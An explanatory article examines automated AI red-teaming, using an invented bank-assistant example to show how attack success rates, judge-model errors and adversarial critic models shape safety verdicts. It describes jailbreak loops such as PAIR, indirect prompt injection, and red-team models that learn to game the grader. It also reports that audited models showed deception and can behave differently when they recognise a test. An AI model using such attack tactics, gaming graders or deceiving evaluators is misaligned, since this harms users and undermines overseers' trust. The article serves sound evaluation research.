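# Adversarial critic models in AI red-teaming and their effect on evaluators' safety judgements

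## From an attack on a model to a verdict on its safety

In AI red-teaming, people or automated systems pretend to be an adversary and attack an AI system to find its vulnerabilities (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). The name comes from military war games, in which a "red team" had to think like the enemy to expose weaknesses in its own side's plans. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the practice then moved into cybersecurity, where red teams simulate break-ins, and later into the testing of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

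Much of this work no longer needs a person at the keyboard. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, and 190 of them used automated attackers. One language model writes the attacks, another scores the replies, and a third may write up what went wrong. At the end of the chain someone still has to conclude something about the system, and the conclusion can be expensive: in September 2026 OpenAI shelved the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. (A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out nearly two months later, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) relates.)

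Do the adversarial models in that chain make the final conclusion more accurate, or do they distort it? A small invented example makes this question easier to think about.

### A bank tests its assistant

Suppose a bank has built a chat assistant that answers customers' questions and can look up account records. Before launch, the bank wants to know whether someone could get it to cause harm. The assistant is the target model, the one being tested for safety. Engineers test it with a red-team model, which writes inputs meant to make the target misbehave. They give the red-team model 100 goals, such as obtaining a stranger's balance or learning how to get a payment past the fraud checks. It makes ten attempts at each goal, producing 1,000 attacks and 1,000 replies from the target.

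Nobody at the bank has time to read all the assistant's replies, so a judge model (a language model that gives an output a score or verdict) marks each one harmful or safe. A critic model then reads the transcripts and writes a report on the assistant's faults, including the exchanges that show them best. The report goes to the bank's release manager, who decides whether customers get the assistant. She must follow the bank's rule that no more than 6% of the attacks may draw out a harmful reply.

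The evaluator is whoever reaches the conclusion at issue. The judge model evaluates whether a single reply is harmful, and the manager evaluates whether the assistant is fit for release, though a bank that wanted a faster decision might use a judge model for that too. Feffer and colleagues found some exercises with a single prompting role and others with separate roles for prompting, judging and reporting. One language model can fill several of these roles under different instructions.

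"Adversarial" describes two different jobs here. The red-team model provokes failures in the assistant, and anyone can check the result by looking for a stranger's balance in the transcript. The critic model sends nothing to the assistant. It writes to the evaluator, here the manager, arguing that failures exist and that they matter. Its success depends on what she ends up believing, which is a much looser test. The critic may point her to a failure she would have overlooked. It may also give her an adversarial framing, meaning wording, a role or a selection of cases that makes the assistant seem more likely to be faulty than the findings support.

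Of the 22 practitioners whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed, all with a computer science background, 20 treated red-teaming as a search through a vast space of possible prompts for ones that provoke failures. Such a search is good at showing that a failure can happen. If the assistant reads out a stranger's balance even once, the bank has a problem. But the red-team model was searching for that exchange, so its success alone gives the manager little idea how often ordinary customers would run into it. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, also distinguish red-teaming as an "existence proof", which they consider valuable, from red-teaming as measurement. They criticise people for comparing success rates to conclude that one system is safer than another, or one attack method better, when the rates often represent different quantities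 or measure them poorly.

### Counting successes and errors

Evaluators usually measure the attack success rate, the share of attacks that the scorer judges to have produced harmful output. The bank's judge model flags 80 of the 1,000 replies, so the rate is 8%.

The bank's success rate depends on whether it counts attacks or goals. The 80 flagged replies are 8% of the 1,000 attacks, but they might fall under 30 of the 100 goals. If the bank counts a goal as met when any of the ten attempts at it succeeds, the same transcripts give a rate of 30%. Chouldechova and colleagues note that published attack success rates, despite the name, generally give the share of goals, and that studies differ in how they get from attacks to goals. Repetition alone can greatly raise the share of goals met. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one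 success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. A goal with a 5% chance per attempt then has a 40% chance over ten attempts. One method they examined used 392 attempts, which turns a 1% chance per attempt into 98%. An attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what it is a share of. For the bank, it will mean the share of attacks.

Then there is the judge model's own accuracy. Suppose that careful reviewers later do read all 1,000 replies, and that 50 turn out to be really harmful:

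| | Judge model flags it | Judge model passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply really harmful | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Reply really safe | 40 | 910 | 950 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

The 10 harmful replies that the judge model passed are misses, and the 40 safe replies that it flagged are false alarms. In a false alarm, the assistant may have refused to reset a stranger's password, and the judge flagged the reply because it contained the words "reset" and "password". Precision is the share of flagged replies that are harmful, here 40 out of 80, or 50%. The true attack success rate was 5%, which is within the bank's limit, but the reported rate of 8% exceeds it.

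This judge model is not a bad one. It caught 80% of the harmful replies and wrongly flagged only about 4% of the safe ones. The trouble is that there were so many safe ones. Chouldechova and colleagues give the general relation, where α is the true rate:

expected reported rate = (share of harmful replies caught × α) + (share of safe replies wrongly flagged × (1 − α))

For the bank, the reported rate is 0.80 × 0.05 + 0.042 × 0.95, or about 8%, with correct detections and false alarms each contributing about 4 percentage points. Suppose the engineers then repair the assistant so that only 10 replies in 1,000 are harmful. The same judge model would catch 8 of them and raise about 42 false alarms. The true rate would fall from 5% to 1%, but the reported rate would fall only from 8% to 5%. Precision would drop to 16%, because false alarms make up a larger share of flagged replies as the assistant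 gets safer.

Judge errors can also distort comparisons between systems. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both give in to half of all attacks, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the replies from each. Yet its verdicts give an expected attack success rate of 60% for the first system and 46% for the second. The rates differ because the judge flags 90% of the harmful replies and 30% of the safe ones from the first system, compared with 76% and 16% from the second, a difference that overall accuracy doesn't show.

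Errors of this size do occur in practice. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared eight automated scorers from the red-teaming literature on identical outputs. The first author also hand-labelled 1,040 of these outputs, all replies by two of Meta's Llama models to harmful requests with an attack string attached, and found 48 successful attacks. Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, missed 3 of the 48 and raised 20 false alarms, a precision of 69%. The classifier that comes with the HarmBench benchmark raised only 6 false alarms, a precision of 82%, but missed 21 successes. OpenAI's moderation tool missed 35 and raised 45 false alarms, a precision of 22%. The study tested verdicts on single replies against one person's labels, which it treats as a reference point and not as the truth. Even so, a bank using the HarmBench classifier would miss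 nearly half of what that person labelled harmful, and the classifier's high precision would not reveal this because precision doesn't count missed successes.

### Where bias can enter

So far the errors are those of an instrument. The release manager can make others, and psychologists have names for them.

A framing effect occurs when people choose differently between the same options depending on how those options are described. In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman showed that people's choices between the same health programmes changed depending on whether the outcomes were described as lives saved or as deaths. The manager may feel differently about an assistant that "withstood 95% of attacks" and one that "failed 50 times", though both describe the same replies. Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first figure or verdict one sees. If she starts from 8% and later learns that half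 the flags were false alarms, she may revise her view, but by less than she should. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and weigh evidence in ways that fit a conclusion one already holds or has just heard. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output over other evidence, including one's own reading.

In the bank's test, bias can enter through the red-team model's instructions, the scoring of its results, and the reading of the critic's report.

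**The instructions.** If the 100 goals written at the bank all concern account records, the red-team model will find leaks of account records but not, say, ruinous advice on loans. Feffer and colleagues describe risk coverage as a design decision, not a discovery. They also tested the effect of wording by giving one attacker model 45 versions of real red-teaming instructions, for 22,500 attacks in all. Attack success rates tended to be higher when the instructions contained examples and lower when they spelled out a definition of harm. They call this a framing effect, a term that fits some of their results better than others. Tversky and Kahneman kept the options fixed and changed only the description, but an instruction that names a different or narrower risk gives the red-team model a different task. Adding examples to an otherwise unchanged request is closer to the original idea. In both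 cases the outcome was an attack success rate, and no one had to judge whether a system was safe.

Some of the disagreement among the scorers that Wan and colleagues compared came from errors, such as when OpenAI's moderation tool flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. Some came from different definitions of harm. When asked for fake news, one Llama model produced an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Two scorers flagged it for violence, and two others let it pass as parody. A scorer that counts every reply without a refusal measures something different from one that counts only text that could plausibly hurt someone, but both results are called the attack success rate. The bank's judge model uses one such measure, and the manager may never learn which.

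The critic's report gives the manager a number, a selection of transcripts and an argument, all supporting the same conclusion. Anchoring, confirmation bias and automation bias would affect her judgement at this stage. A judge model might not do better, since *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) found confirmation bias even in judge models that had tools for checking the facts. Those models were judging whether an AI agent had completed a task, however, not whether a model was safe.

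### Distortion

A critic's report is supposed to change minds, so a changed verdict doesn't by itself show whether the critic improved or distorted the evaluator's judgement. The change can be based on what the assistant actually did. Suppose the manager is ready to approve the assistant, and the critic model points her to several of the 10 replies that the judge model missed. She reads them and holds the release because the assistant gave out account numbers to anyone who claimed to be a relative.

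Suppose she has the reviewers' full count, 50 harmful replies in 1,000, and is about to approve the assistant under the 6% rule. The critic's report opens with the eight worst exchanges, all already included in the count, and describes the assistant as "fundamentally unsafe". She holds the release, although she has learned nothing new about the assistant and the rule has not changed. This is distortion, a change in the verdict that the findings do not warrant. The findings are what the target did under the attacks, correctly scored, together with how the attacks came about. So if 40 false alarms push the reported rate over the bank's limit and the manager stops the release for that reason, her verdict is also distorted, even if she read the report calmly.

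A distorted judgement can still be correct. The assistant might have a grave flaw that no attack exposed. In that case, the manager who held it back because of a lurid opening page made the right decision by luck, and she would be unwise to count on that luck with the next assistant.

Evaluators can also read too much into a report that finds few problems. The report may find little because the red-team model is weak, its goals are narrow, or the judge model misses many failures. A manager who takes it as proof that the assistant is safe has gone beyond her findings, and a bank that wants to launch on Monday has an incentive to make this mistake. Bengio and colleagues warn that the absence of identified risks does not mean that the risks are low, particularly where the red team had little access or few resources.

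## How automated red-team models and evaluation panels are built

A red-team model may find few problems because it is weak, or many because it had thousands of tries. To interpret either result, an evaluator needs to know what the developers rewarded the model for and which of its attempts they counted.

### A loop that stops at success

The simplest design needs no training. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, introduced PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), which sets one ordinary language model to attack another. It works in four steps:

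1. The red-team model receives a goal, such as obtaining a phishing email, and writes a prompt meant to achieve it.
2. The target model answers, with no memory of earlier attempts.
3. A judge model reads the prompt and the answer and marks the attempt as a success or a failure.
4. After a failure, the prompt, the answer and the mark go back to the red-team model, which writes a new prompt. After a success, the search for that goal ends.

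The red-team model can see its whole conversation and adds a short assessment of its progress to each new prompt. Its instructions suggest role-play, a logical argument or an appeal to authority. Chao and colleagues ran 30 conversations per goal, each at most three rounds long, so a search ended at the first success or after 90 queries. They kept the conversations short because most successes came in the first or second round. In conversations of more than 50 rounds, the red-team model tended to get stuck repeating itself.

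PAIR does not train its red-team model, so it has no reward in the technical sense. But its stopping rule has a similar effect, because only the first success for each goal counts.

The test used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. PAIR succeeded on 88 requests against Vicuna, an open model, 48 against GPT-4, 4 against Llama 2 and none against Claude 2. These models are long out of date, but Chouldechova and colleagues noted that most studies still report the share of requests on which an attack succeeds.

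Against GPT-4, the attack succeeded on 48% of goals, and the successful searches took 23.7 queries on average. If each of the 52 unsuccessful searches used its full 90 queries, the whole test took about 5,800 queries, and only 0.8% of them succeeded. The 0.8% figure is pulled down by the hardest goals, which use most of the queries because the loop moves on once a goal succeeds. Neither figure is GPT-4's true failure rate, but a release manager who hears 48% will picture a very different system from one who hears 0.8%. The paper reports the share of goals and the average number of queries per success, an average that excludes failed searches.

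An attack's measured success rate depends on the red-team model as well as the target. Against Vicuna, PAIR succeeded on 88% of goals with Mixtral as the red-team model, 78% with Vicuna itself and 69% with GPT-3.5. Chao and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5's safety training made it a weaker attacker. The success rate also depends on the judge. The researchers chose Meta's Llama Guard because it raised few false alarms, although it had missed 47% of the successes that human experts identified in a trial.

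### Rewarding success, then variety

Developers can also train the red-team model by reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a numerical reward for each output and gradually becomes more likely to produce outputs that earn high rewards. The obvious choice is to reward successful attacks.

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) found that rewarding a red-team model for drawing offensive replies can lead it to repeat a question that works. They first had a model that had not been trained for the task write half a million questions for a chatbot, and 18,444 of these (3.7%) drew an offensive reply. They then trained red-team models with a reward for replies that a classifier scored as offensive. One of these models drew an offensive reply more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you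 were invisible, what would you do?"

The chatbot was the same throughout, so an evaluator would be wrong to read the rise from 3.7% to 40% as a decline in its safety. Thousands of the successes exposed much the same weakness, so counting each as a separate weakness would overstate how many the chatbot has.

At OpenAI, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, tried to get success and variety together. An ordinary language model first writes a large number of goals, each with its own yes-or-no question for a judge model, such as whether the reply urges the user to exercise daily. The red-team model then makes a series of attacks on each goal, and each attack earns

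reward = success × similarity to an example × difference from earlier attacks × brevity

The similarity term applies only to the first attack on a goal. It keeps the red-team model close to an example written for that goal. The examples vary, so the attacks should too. The difference term applies to later attacks. Brevity is included because the model could otherwise make an attack look new by padding it with arbitrary text.

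Multiplying the reward terms keeps the model from neglecting any one of them. With only two terms, success and difference, each scored from 0 to 1, an attack that scores 0.9 for success and 0.1 for difference has the same average as one that scores 0.5 for both. But their products are 0.09 and 0.25, so an attacker that keeps repeating one successful attack loses most of its reward.

To measure how different an attack is from earlier ones, a computer turns it into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and compares it with the closest earlier attack in the series. But two requests for a satirical article about different crimes score as different even though they use the same trick. Beutel and colleagues therefore removed the part of each embedding that reflected the goal, so that what remained would mostly reflect style and tactics.

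They tested the method on GPT-4 Turbo, with 654 goals that the red-team models had not seen in training:

| Red-team model | Attack success rate | Variety of style (higher is more varied) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, given one example | 1% | 0.67 |
| Trained for success alone | 96% | 0.05 |
| Trained with the full reward | 79% | 0.48 |

The rates average ten attempts per goal over three training runs, so they include failed attempts. When Beutel and colleagues counted only the best attempt in each series, the model trained for success alone and the models trained to vary their attacks all reached 100%.

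"Success" in the table means that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged the reply. The researchers also checked whether the reply did what the assigned goal called for. By that test, the model with the full reward succeeded 3% of the time, and the model trained for success alone never succeeded. The success term used in training averaged the two measures, but the red-team model largely learned to trigger the moderation tool and ignore the goal. A manager could reasonably misread "79% success across 654 goals" as meaning that GPT-4 Turbo complied with most of those requests, when it very rarely produced what was requested. Beutel and colleagues report both measures and warn that a model trained this way may be exploiting the grader's weaknesses instead of the target's.

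Their other experiment, on indirect prompt injection, avoids this problem. In this kind of attack, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or other material that the target reads while helping someone else. No general tool could grade such attacks, so the experiment measured success only by each goal's own question. The full method succeeded 35% of the time, against 2% for the untrained model. The 35% figure is far lower than the 79%, but it is easier to interpret.

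### Auditing agents

PAIR tests its target on one prompt at a time, but some failures, such as hiding a mistake from a customer, require a longer scenario to bring out. Petri (Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions), an open-source tool from Anthropic, uses a language model called an auditor agent to build such a scenario around the target and act it out.

A researcher starts by writing seed instructions describing what to explore. At the bank, they might ask whether the assistant would conceal a mistaken transfer. The auditor then writes the target's system message (the standing instructions a deployed assistant works under), plays the customer, and creates simulated tools. When the assistant looks up the ledger, the auditor invents the entries, so no real money moves. The auditor can also rewind the conversation to try another path, or write the beginning of the target's reply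 and let the target continue. At the end, a judge model scores each transcript from 0 to 1 on several scales, and researchers use the scores to pick the most interesting transcripts.

Petri tested 14 leading models in its first trials and found behaviour such as deception and whistleblowing, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*. The models behaved this way in invented situations, which may bear little resemblance to those at a real bank.

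Version 3.0 of Petri, from May 2026, tries to narrow that gap. Because a model that recognises a test may behave differently from usual, Anthropic added a component named Dish, which can run the scenario with the target's real system prompt and the software that surrounds it in real use. Version 3.0 also connects to Bloom, a tool for examining one chosen behaviour in depth. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that researchers can now adjust the auditor and the target independently. Anthropic says, according to the same article, that it has used Petri in its alignment assessments of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The company has handed the tool's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit.

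The auditor follows instructions and is not rewarded for each failure it provokes, but the transcripts people read are still selected. Every transcript gets a score, and people read mainly the ones that stand out. The auditor can also rewind a conversation and try another path from the same point, which adds a less visible kind of selection. If the assistant first lies to a customer on the fifth path, a reader who sees only that path will think it lied on the first attempt. If the auditor wrote the opening words of a damning reply, the reader also needs to know which words were the assistant's own.

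### Twelve successes, or 1.2%

Suppose the bank repairs its assistant and runs the test again. The red-team model makes 1,000 attempts, and careful reviewers confirm that 12 of them drew a harmful reply. The critic model can accurately report this as "12 successful attacks" or as "1.2% of attempts succeeded".

The count of 12 successes doesn't show how many attempts the red-team model made. It made 1,000, so its success rate was 1.2%. Twelve successes in 50 attempts would be a rate of 24%, four times the bank's 6% limit, and twelve in 12,000 would be 0.1%. If the report prints the 12 transcripts and leaves out the 988 failures, the manager sees only harmful replies and can't tell from them which rate is correct.

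The percentage counts a leaked account number and a rude joke equally. It also doesn't show whether the red-team model found several different weaknesses or the same one repeatedly, as with the "invisible" questions.

The manager needs the percentage to apply the bank's rule, and the engineers need the transcripts to make repairs. A report could serve both in a single sentence: 12 of 1,000 attempts succeeded, under 4 of the 100 goals, and 9 of the 12 used the same trick. (The last two figures are invented as well, but the bank would have them in its logs.)

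An automated red-team system may discard failed test cases before anyone writes a report. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that records how often each attack method has worked and uses that record to choose the next one. A second agent reads new research papers and turns their ideas into further attacks. When a test case fails, the system rewrites it. If a case keeps failing or goes off topic, the system replaces it with a new one modelled on the cases that succeeded.

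This makes AutoRedTeamer a strong attacker. On HarmBench, another public set of harmful requests, it succeeded on 82% against Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 60% for PAIR, and on 28% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 4% for PAIR. But a success rate that covers only the test cases left at the end excludes many of the failures. Without stating anything false, a report could present the bank's 12 successes in 1,000 attempts as 12 successes in 40 surviving cases, or 30%.

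### Judges who never confer

A single judge model makes mistakes, so some developers use a panel of several. These panels differ mainly in how much the judges, and any critic among them, can influence one another.

*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) uses a red-team model to attack a target for up to ten rounds. After each round, three judge models separately score the target's latest reply from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (a complete and usable answer). An attack succeeds when at least two judges give a reply 4 or more. In PAIR, the attacker receives the judge's score and could in principle use it to adjust to the judge's quirks. ADVERSA prevents the attacker from using scores this way by showing it only the target's replies, though the judges still decide when a conversation ends.

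Owiredu-Ashley trained a red-team model because off-the-shelf models made poor attackers. In early trials, GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write an attack. The red-team model learned from about 10,700 examples of attacks, without being rewarded for successful attacks.

The experiment tested five harmful goals on each of three targets, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, for a total of 15 conversations. Four conversations ended in success, three in the first round and one in the second, after the red-team model recast a request for a phishing email as a security exercise. In the other conversations, scores settled towards refusal rather than gradually rising. The success rate was 27% of conversations, or 4 out of roughly 112 replies. ADVERSA keeps the scores from every round, including failures, so readers can calculate both rates.

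Owiredu-Ashley stresses that the results can't rank the three models, because there was only one conversation for each goal and target. They do show that an attacker's failure can be mistaken for a target's resistance. In three rounds, all against Gemini, the red-team model refused to write an attack, and a careless count would record these as rounds Gemini resisted. In earlier trials of up to 30 rounds, the red-team model tended to stop pursuing its goal after about 15 and start thanking the target for its thoughtful insights, so a long transcript without a harmful reply is weak evidence of safety if the attack stopped halfway through.

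### Judges who answer to a critic

*RADAR* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) includes a critic model in its evaluation panel. One judge model checks a reply against written safety rules, and another looks for harm that breaks no explicit rule. The critic challenges both assessments, and the judges revise them. After at most three rounds, an arbiter model reads the whole debate and judges the reply safe or unsafe. All four models work from instructions, whereas some other critic models are trained specifically to critique.

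The critic's instructions cover judges that are too strict or too lenient, but in the paper's worked example the critic argues only for stricter judgements. A user asks how to make a "magic water" that lets people see their ancestors, and the target mentions a ritual tea and suggests reading about herbalism. The rule-checking judge initially rates the reply safe. The critic argues that the question is a veiled request for a hallucinogen, and the judge changes its verdict to unsafe. The other judge had already found the reply unsafe and now gives harsher reasons.

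The reply did not change between rounds. If it would help someone make a drug, the critic corrected the judges' miss. If it is too vague to help anyone, the critic created a false alarm, and the judges' final agreement makes it look better supported than it is.

Chen and colleagues offer a simple mathematical picture of how a judge revises its view:

new view = *λ* × old view + (1 − *λ*) × critic's view

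Here a "view" is a set of probabilities for the different kinds of risk, and *λ*, the judge's stubbornness, is the weight between 0 and 1 that the judge gives its current view in each revision. Suppose *λ* is 0.7 and the critic's view stays fixed. After three rounds, which contain two revisions, the judge's original view counts for 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, and the critic's for 51%. The real models exchange text and don't do this calculation, but it illustrates how judges move towards the critic whether or not the critic is right, which makes the critic's accuracy very important.

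RADAR correctly judged 97.4% of 800 difficult replies that human experts had labelled, compared with 90.2% for Llama Guard 3, the best single judge. The test covered safety verdicts on single replies, not on whole systems. The main results do not include a false-alarm rate, the most important figure for a panel with a critic in it, but other figures in the paper limit how high it could be, provided they describe the same runs. Meta's Llama 3.1, working alone, judged 89.6% of all the replies correctly but at most about 70% of the unsafe ones, which is possible only if roughly two-thirds or more of the replies were safe. RADAR misjudged 2.6% of all the replies, so even if every error was a false alarm, it wrongly flagged no more than about 4% of the safe ones. The critic therefore did not make the panel flag replies indiscriminately in this test.

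The same four models got 91.8% right when they voted without debate, and 92.6% with free debate, no assigned roles and a majority vote. The full design added nearly five more percentage points, but it introduced the critic, the specialised judges and the arbiter all at once, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain, if any, came from the critic.

The paper's abstract reports results selectively. Its figure of a 28.87% improvement over the strongest alternative matches the result on DiaSafety, one of three public datasets in the study, which showed the largest gain of all four datasets. Accuracy there rose from 61.3% to 79.0%, a gain of 17.7 percentage points, or 28.87% of the starting figure. On the 800 difficult replies, the gain was 7.2 points.

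### Jurors with a temperament

*ProofAgent Harness* (Bousetouane, 2026) describes a testing tool maintained by Bousetouane's company, ProofAgent.ai. A planner model chooses traps from a library, and a conductor model works them into a long conversation with the target, which ran to 25 turns in the published tests. The conductor does not score the conversation. That is left to a panel of jurors, who read the complete transcript afterwards, score it from 0 to 10 on measures such as safety and resistance to manipulation, and cite the turns that support each score. The panel has a rigorous juror, a lenient one and a contrarian one who searches for hidden failures.

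If the scores for a measure differ too much, the jurors can read one another's reasons and score again. The final score is the median of the three. The tool also calculates a confidence figure, which is 1 minus a tenth of the gap between the highest and lowest scores.

If the rigorous juror gives the bank's assistant 7 for safety, the lenient juror 9 and the contrarian 3, the median is 7 and the confidence is 0.4. The contrarian could drop its score to 0 without changing the median. But if it persuades the rigorous juror to go down to 5 in the second vote, the median falls to 5. The median protects the result from a single extreme score but not from a persuasive argument. The panel also leans towards fault-finding from the start, because two of its three members are instructed to be demanding. Whenever the lenient juror scores highest, the result is the higher of the other two scores.

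Bousetouane used two versions of the tool, one running on a large model and the other on a small one (Gemma 4B), to test agents for medical triage, privacy support, programming and customer service. The agents ran on GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. In seven of eight comparisons, the two versions' overall scores were within 0.4 points of each other. In the eighth, the large version gave a customer-service agent 6.6 and the small version gave it 9.0. Bousetouane attributes this gap to subtle failures, such as revealing restricted billing details under a fictional pretext. The experiment had no human verdicts for comparison, so agreement between the versions doesn't show that either was right. It also didn't test a panel without the contrarian.

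The report the manager receives links each score to particular turns, so she can check the evidence herself. The confidence figure falls with disagreement in either direction, but the specific warnings only give her reasons to doubt a good result. The tool records a dissent only when a juror scores well below the final figure. It also warns when the scores are uniformly high, since the attacks may have been too weak, but not when they are uniformly low.

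## The view that critics make evaluators more accurate

A contrarian juror or a critic model is useful if it points out real faults that the evaluator would have missed. The case for critics starts from the idea that a fault is easier to recognise than to find. Suppose the bank's assistant gives a customer a long and mostly sensible answer about a joint account that mentions the other holder's new address halfway through. A manager skimming 200 transcripts in an afternoon may well miss that sentence. If a critic model quotes it and explains whose address it is, she needs perhaps a minute to see that the assistant has leaked personal data.

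She has now learned something about the assistant. If the critic is wrong because the address was the customer's own, she can find that out just as quickly and drop the complaint. An evaluator who checks every claim loses little except time from a bad critique, and may gain a lot from a good one. Leaving the critic out wouldn't make her neutral, because she would still see the assistant's fluent replies and probably the engineers' account of how well it did, and those can mislead her too.

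This argument holds only if evaluators miss a fair number of faults, critics can find them, and evaluators check what critics tell them. Researchers have tested all three conditions, but on summaries, computer programs, logic puzzles and mathematics. None of their experiments measured judgements of whether an AI system, or even a single reply, was safe.

### Eight critiques beside a summary

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, ran an early test of the idea at OpenAI. They trained a language model to write critiques by imitating ones that people had written. The critiques addressed short summaries of one aspect of a longer passage, such as a story's setting. In one example, a summary described a story about a quiet king as set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the setting was a video game.

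Paid evaluators had to list as many faults in a summary as they could. Some worked alone, while others also saw up to eight critiques from the model, each with the model's estimate of how helpful it was, and could adopt any of them with a click. The summaries came from three sources: the model itself, a person writing an honest summary, and the same person deliberately including a flaw that was hard to spot. Six evaluators worked on each question, one for each combination of source and working method, so nobody read the same passage twice.

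Evaluators who saw the model's critiques listed about 50% more faults and took only slightly longer. They could have produced longer lists just by accepting whatever the model suggested. The deliberately flawed summaries are a better test of accuracy because their writers had recorded the flaw. Evaluators with critiques found it 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those without.

The same writers also judged whether the evaluators' other complaints were valid. They accepted 71% of the complaints made with help and 73% of those made without it, so the evaluators' precision barely changed. With help, the average number of valid complaints per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96. These figures imply that invalid complaints rose as well, from roughly 0.23 per summary to 0.39.

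Evaluators also became harsher. For summaries written by the model, the share in which they found any fault rose from 54% to 78%, and the average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. The rating is the closest thing in this experiment to an overall verdict, but it is also the hardest result to interpret because no one knew the right rating. The critiques may have corrected evaluators who had been too generous, or eight complaints beside a decent summary may have made it look worse than it was. The critique model had to produce a critique even when a summary was perfect, so some of those complaints could only have been quibbles or mistakes. Saunders and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to tell misleading critiques of good work from good critiques of poor work.

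### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

Two years later OpenAI tried the same approach on code, where people can more easily determine whether a fault is real. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to review code written by ChatGPT. CriticGPT quotes passages from the code and comments on each.

One CriticGPT example is close to a safety test. Someone asks for a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checks whether the file's path begins with those characters. CriticGPT identifies the flaw in this check, which a user could get around by giving another folder a similar name, such as "/safedir2". Many programmers would overlook this flaw, but it is easy to understand once explained.

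Training used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward is based on people's ratings of the model's outputs. The "people" here were contractors whom OpenAI already paid to help train ChatGPT. The process had five steps:

1. **Inserting bugs.** Contractors edited ChatGPT's code to add subtle bugs, and described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. They tried each one on an existing critic model, which was supposed to miss it at least once in three attempts.
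2. **Rating critiques.** The contractor who had inserted a bug compared four critiques of the altered code, three of them by models and one based on the contractor's own description. The ratings covered whether a critique caught the inserted bug, whether it missed other serious problems, whether it contained an invented problem or a nitpick, and how good it was overall.
3. **Training a reward model.** A separate model learned to predict the contractors' overall rankings.
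4. **Reinforcement learning.** CriticGPT wrote critiques, and the reward model's scores served as its reward.
5. **Searching.** When CriticGPT reviews a new piece of code, it writes many partial and complete critiques, and a search procedure picks one.

The inserted bugs gave contractors something definite to look for. Without a known bug, they often disagreed about which of two critiques was better. Critics trained only on unaltered code also did much worse in automated tests. But the contractors' ratings still set the reward, so a convincing complaint about an obscure programming library could earn a good rating from someone who did not know the library.

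The search deals with a trade-off that will matter to anyone who uses critics. The more complaints a critique makes, the more likely it is to include the real bug, and the more likely it is to include one that does not exist. The procedure forces CriticGPT to start quoting a passage, collects four possible continuations, and keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. It then forces each of those to go on to another passage. Four rounds of this yield 28 candidate critiques, and the procedure chooses the one with the highest value of

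reward model's score + length bonus × number of passages quoted

A large bonus tends to select long critiques that catch more bugs but also invent more, while a small bonus favours shorter, more reliable ones. In the standard setting, CriticGPT quoted four passages on average. McAleese and colleagues say they do not know which balance is best for the people reading the critiques. If the bank used such a critic, whoever set the bonus would partly determine how many faults the report listed for the release manager.

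### Better critiques and better verdicts

The main tests compared CriticGPT's critiques with those of contractors who reported a median of five years' work with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. Other contractors then rated the critiques without knowing who or what had written them. When the bugs were mistakes that ChatGPT had made and a person had already caught, they preferred CriticGPT's critique 63% of the time. When the bugs had been inserted, they preferred model-written critiques more than 80% of the time, and the models also caught far more of the bugs.

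In another condition, contractors edited CriticGPT's drafts, often deleting comments and sometimes adding their own. The edited critiques were more thorough than those of contractors working alone and about as thorough as CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT's critiques, but more than those of contractors working alone. This fits the argument for critics fairly well, since people kept the useful complaints and removed some, though not all, of the bad ones.

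McAleese and colleagues also looked for faults that evaluators had missed in ordinary work. They ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training examples that one contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were not code. Whenever the critic flagged a possible problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave a similarly low rating only 6% of the time.

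The comparison makes the critic look somewhat better than it is. The critic had already picked out the answers in the first group as suspicious, and their reviewers had just read a complaint, which might have led them to mark some answers down. But the reviewers clearly did not accept every complaint, since in about three cases out of four they did not agree that it warranted a substantially lower rating.

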